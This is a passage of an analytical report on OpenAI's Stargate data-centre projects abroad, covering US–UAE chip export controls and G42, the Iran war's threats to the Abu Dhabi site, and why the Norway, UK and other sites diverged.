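Their worry about China was partly about G42's history. Under President Biden, the company had promised to unwind its ties with the Chinese technology group Huawei as part of a partnership with Microsoft. Mattone reported that critics also feared the computing power could be rented to Beijing, which would let China use the chips without moving them from Abu Dhabi. Preventing this requires checking who the customers are and what they run, because an inspector who only counts the chips in a building would not detect it.

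To address this, both governments promised stricter checks on customers, and Al Otaiba described a "Regulated Technology Environment" with regular audits, outside validation and oversight by both countries. By April 2026 the State Department considered G42's version "already operational" (Bloomberg, *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting*, 2026). Core42's head, Talal Al Kaissi, argued that the July rule would strengthen security and called some commentary on it inaccurate (Combs, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, 2026).

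The administration also answered that Americans would be in charge of the chips. Lutnick told lawmakers in 2025 that allies could buy chips "provided they're run by an approved American data center operator". David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, expected American cloud companies to own and operate the "vast majority" of the UAE's advanced chips. This argument was good while only American companies held licences, but it is weaker now that G42 can import chips without one. It still largely holds for Stargate UAE, because both operators are American.

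Sacks also argued that refusing to sell would drive Gulf countries towards Huawei. Huawei had approached Emirati customers, but offered only a few thousand older chips and remote access to better ones in China. Some of his colleagues took the small offer as a sign that Huawei could not yet compete, which would give Washington less reason to hurry.

Critics in Washington also questioned putting so much computing power abroad. American operators can control who uses a data centre in Abu Dhabi, but they cannot move it out of range of a regional war, as the conflict with Iran later showed. The matching promise is meant to answer this objection by adding at least as much capacity in the United States. It adds capacity only if the UAE pays for data centres that nobody else would have built. American projects already had many willing investors, so some of the matching capacity would probably have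 been built anyway.

Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to the July rule on different grounds, calling it "corrupt". *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC report, explains that MGX had used a digital currency from World Liberty Financial, a company linked to Trump's family, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Warren also said that the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty. CNBC found no evidence in the rule that these dealings had influenced it.

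Outsiders cannot easily judge the replies to security concerns, because the Commerce Department did not publish the requirements it set for G42 in November 2025. The Middle East Institute, which supports the chip sales, asked for the requirements to be made public so that chipmakers and data centre operators would know what rules to plan for. Publication would also let critics check whether the rules cover customers who rent the chips remotely.

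## What happened at the sites in Abu Dhabi, Norway, Britain and India

OpenAI has announced data centre plans under the Stargate name, or as part of Stargate, in six countries outside the United States. The Abu Dhabi plan came first, and its site is the only one known to be under construction with OpenAI still involved. In the table, "original partner" means any company that OpenAI named in January 2025.

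| Project | Announced | Local builder | Planned size | OpenAI's role | Other original partners | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | May 2025 | G42 | 1 GW | Operator and customer | Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank | Under construction |
| Stargate Norway | July 2025 | Nscale and Aker | 230 MW | Planned customer for about half | Nvidia; later Microsoft | Under construction, probably for Microsoft |
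| Stargate UK | September 2025 | Nscale | 8,000 chips, rising to 31,000 | Possible customer | Nvidia | Paused in April 2026 |
| South Korea | October 2025 | Samsung and SK | 20 MW at first | Partner and possible customer | None | Preliminary agreements; progress unclear |
| Stargate Argentina | October 2025 | Sur Energy | Up to 500 MW | Possible customer | None | Letter of intent; progress unclear |
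| India | February 2026 | Tata | 100 MW, possibly 1 GW | First customer | None | Agreement signed; progress unclear |

### Abu Dhabi: the first 200 megawatts

Khazna Data Centres, a G42 company, is building Stargate UAE. In December 2025, Mubadala's Al Mubarak told an investment conference that the first 200 MW would be ready in the third quarter of 2026. More than 5,000 people were working on the site at the time, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025).

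By the end of the third quarter of 2026, no one had announced that the cluster was running. In late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still gave 2026 as the start year for the first 200 MW, with no specific date. By early December there was no public report that it had started.

Epoch AI listed the site at 0 MW on 23 November 2026 and projected that two buildings of 100 MW each would be operating on 1 December. Its latest satellite image of the site dates from November 2025, when both buildings were partly complete, so neither figure is based on recent imagery. Epoch based its forecast on a similar data centre in Ajman, another emirate, which fell more than a year behind schedule and is now due in December 2026. The Abu Dhabi buildings looked three to six months behind the one in Ajman but were going up faster, so Epoch expects both sites to be ready at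 about the same time.

That image predates the war with Iran, which began in February 2026. Iran and later the United States blockaded the Strait of Hormuz, which delayed hardware deliveries, according to DW's *How the Iran war impacts Abu Dhabi's AI plans* (2026). The buildings may therefore open later than Epoch projected.

It is unclear whether any of the Nvidia chips that reached the UAE in May went to Stargate UAE. *UAE doubles down on US tech and AI ambitions amid Iran war* (Essaid, 2026) describes the shipment as part of an effort to build "sovereign" AI systems that keep sensitive data under national control. That effort includes a large order from Aleria, a different Emirati company.

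OpenAI also already has some computing capacity in the UAE. In November 2026 Altman visited Abu Dhabi for the signing of four agreements. One covers a pilot in which OpenAI's models help officials check applications against government rules, starting with food imports. The pilot runs on chips in data centres inside the UAE, according to *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026). Those chips could be in the first part of Stargate UAE, but a pilot needs far less than 200 MW and could run in many other data centres.

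Epoch's median estimate for reaching the full gigawatt is January 2028. Even if Khazna had started eight more buildings at once in December 2025 and finished each in 18 months, the site would not reach a gigawatt until the third quarter of 2027. Epoch's November 2025 image showed no clear evidence of work on any of those eight.

### The war with Iran

After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf countries that host American forces. In March it damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted six months later, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

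On 3 April Iran threatened Stargate UAE by name. Brigadier General Ebrahim Zolfaghari of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps released a video showing the site from above. The Next Web (2026) reported that Iran would strike if the United States carried out its threatened attacks on Iranian civilian infrastructure. Days earlier the Guard had named 18 American technology companies as military targets. Stargate UAE's American partners helped it get its chips, but they probably also made it a more attractive target.

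The video included a map of the site's location, which had not been public. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site was near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had already attacked. Reuters did not report any strike on Stargate UAE itself.

In September, six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans for the 5 GW campus. Four of them expected a network of data centres across the country instead of a single campus in Abu Dhabi. Officials were also considering:

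- drone and missile interceptors, and equipment to jam electronic signals;
- blast-resistant concrete, with more backup power and cooling;
- underground buildings, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's.

Reuters could not determine how close the UAE was to a final plan, or what the changes would do to costs and timing.

Two of the sources expected the first phase to stay where it was, with extra protection against air attacks. Reuters uses "first phase" for the whole $30 billion, 1 GW cluster. If its sources did too, the UAE would mainly be moving the other 4 GW, which is not part of Stargate. But Al Mubarak had used "first phase" for the first 200 MW alone. If the sources meant that, the remaining 800 MW of Stargate UAE could also move, which would be easier if Khazna has not started building that part.

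G42 replied that work on the campus was "progressing as planned" and that the details were under "continuous review" for security and resilience. OpenAI said it was making "good progress". Neither company denied that the rest of the campus might be spread out, and G42's reply does not rule out changes to the project.

An on-the-record interview also gives some support to Reuters' unnamed sources. Aleria's chief executive, Eric Leandri, said his company had first thought of building one data centre. "Now we have to distribute it, especially for security reasons," he said, according to Essaid. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both G42 and the holding company that Aleria is affiliated with, so the people planning the campus have probably heard the same argument.

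The war does not seem to have weakened the UAE's commitment to AI. Sebastian Sons, a researcher at the German think tank CARPO, told DW that the country had invested so much that "turning around won't be an option". He expected long-term damage only if the conflict lasted a long time and the UAE could not adapt.

### Norway: Microsoft takes OpenAI's place

OpenAI announced Stargate Norway in July 2025 with Nscale, a British data centre company, and Aker, a Norwegian industrial group. They planned a 230 MW site near Narvik, in the far north, where hydropower is cheap. OpenAI was to commit to renting about half of the site's computing capacity. By April 2026 OpenAI had not signed a contract, and Microsoft took the capacity.

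Construction in Norway has continued without OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* names Microsoft as the likely user and Nscale as the likely owner of the chips, and does not mention OpenAI or Stargate. Site preparation had begun by July 2023, two years before OpenAI's announcement. In July 2026 the cooling equipment on the first building looked complete, though Epoch believed no building was operating yet. It expected two buildings, with 92 MW of IT power, to be running by the end of the year.

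Narvik could therefore open at about the same time as the first part of Stargate UAE. Epoch projects slightly more computing power for Narvik's 92 MW than for Abu Dhabi's 200 MW, probably because it expects Narvik to use newer chips.

Reports conflict on whether OpenAI will still use the Norwegian site, in Narvik, by renting from Microsoft. Much of the conflict goes away if using the site's chips is treated as separate from having a contract for the site. OpenAI buys a lot of cloud computing from Microsoft, which could run some of OpenAI's work in Narvik without any agreement between OpenAI and Nscale. OpenAI would then be one of Microsoft's cloud customers, with no claim on the building. OpenAI may still use Narvik, but Stargate Norway as announced appears to have ended.

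Something similar happened in Abilene, where Microsoft moved in after OpenAI dropped its plans to expand. In both places the developers could replace OpenAI because they controlled the site and another company wanted the capacity.

### Britain: a small project on hold

Stargate UK was much smaller. In September 2025 OpenAI, Nscale and Nvidia announced that OpenAI would explore renting up to 8,000 Nvidia chips in early 2026, and perhaps 31,000 later. At OpenAI's US ratio of about 400,000 chips per gigawatt, 8,000 chips would need about 20 MW and 31,000 would need nearly 80 MW, less than a tenth of Stargate UAE's capacity.

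OpenAI paused the British project in April 2026 and blamed energy costs and regulation in Britain. British industrial electricity was already among the most expensive in Europe when OpenAI announced the project seven months earlier.

A rough calculation suggests that higher power prices would make Britain less attractive but might not, on their own, stop a project that OpenAI badly wanted. A 20 MW data centre running all year uses about 175 million kilowatt-hours. If British power cost 10 cents more per kilowatt-hour than power elsewhere, the data centre would cost about $17.5 million more a year to run. At Epoch AI's estimate for the first part of Stargate UAE, $7.6 billion for 200 MW, building and equipping 20 MW would cost about $760 million. The extra electricity would cost a little over 2% of that each year.

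Norway is another reason for doubt. Electricity at Narvik costs 4 to 5 cents per unit, compared with up to 10 cents elsewhere in Europe, according to Epoch AI. Yet OpenAI did not sign a contract there either.

OpenAI may have had better options. The 3 GW of American capacity it added in early 2026 was about 150 times the 20 MW first stage of Stargate UK. A company arranging capacity on that scale has little reason to spend time on such a small site unless it needs computers in that country, for example to serve customers whose data cannot leave it. OpenAI's stated reasons could still be part of the explanation, since high costs matter more when cheaper sites are available.

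### India, South Korea and Argentina

In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to become the first customer of HyperVault, the data centre business of the Indian company Tata Consultancy Services. The agreement starts at 100 MW and could grow to 1 GW, the planned size of Stargate UAE.

"Stargate India" does not appear to be an official name. OpenAI called its wider programme "OpenAI for India" and described the data centre as part of Stargate, which fits its use of "Stargate" as a brand. Tata supplies the data centre and OpenAI rents it. No original Stargate partner besides OpenAI has an announced role. It is unclear how much of the first 100 MW Tata has built.

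The South Korean agreements of October 2025 are more directly connected to the American project. Samsung and SK agreed to supply memory chips for Stargate, and OpenAI discussed small data centres in South Korea with both groups. The chips could go into American data centres whether or not anyone builds the Korean ones.

That same month, OpenAI and the energy company Sur Energy signed a letter of intent for a data centre of up to 500 MW in Argentina. Such letters are usually not binding. OpenAI was a possible customer there, as it was in Britain.

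### What sets Abu Dhabi apart

At least three differences between Abu Dhabi and the other five cases could each help explain why OpenAI still has a role there.

G42, which is building the Abu Dhabi site, has state backing. It can build before a customer's rent covers the cost because Abu Dhabi wants an AI industry as well as a return on the buildings. Nscale and Aker are private companies that need paying tenants, so they had good reason to accept Microsoft in Norway when OpenAI had not signed.

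Oracle is an operator of Stargate UAE, so OpenAI could repeat an arrangement it already had in the United States. Oracle has no announced role in any of the other five countries.

The project also depends on the agreement between the American and Emirati governments to trade chips for investment. A withdrawal by OpenAI would embarrass both governments and could make it harder for the UAE to argue for more chips.

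The British case weakens the argument from diplomacy. The United States and Britain signed a technology agreement in the same week that OpenAI announced Stargate UK, but OpenAI still paused the project. However, Britain did not need a special deal to buy Nvidia's chips, so Stargate UK depended less on the agreement. An agreement between governments may matter only when the project depends on it.

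Six cases are too few to tell these explanations apart. Abu Dhabi had state backing, Oracle and the bargain over chips, and no other case has the same state-backed builder without Oracle, or Oracle without the bargain. Stargate UAE is also the oldest of the six and by far the largest firm plan, and either its age or its size could have kept OpenAI involved. A second Gulf project with a state-backed builder but a different operator would be a better test.

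The answer also depends on what counts as success. Norway may do as well as Abu Dhabi at producing a working data centre, though it has none of the three features. Abu Dhabi is ahead of Norway and Britain in keeping OpenAI involved, but the Indian site is too recent to judge.
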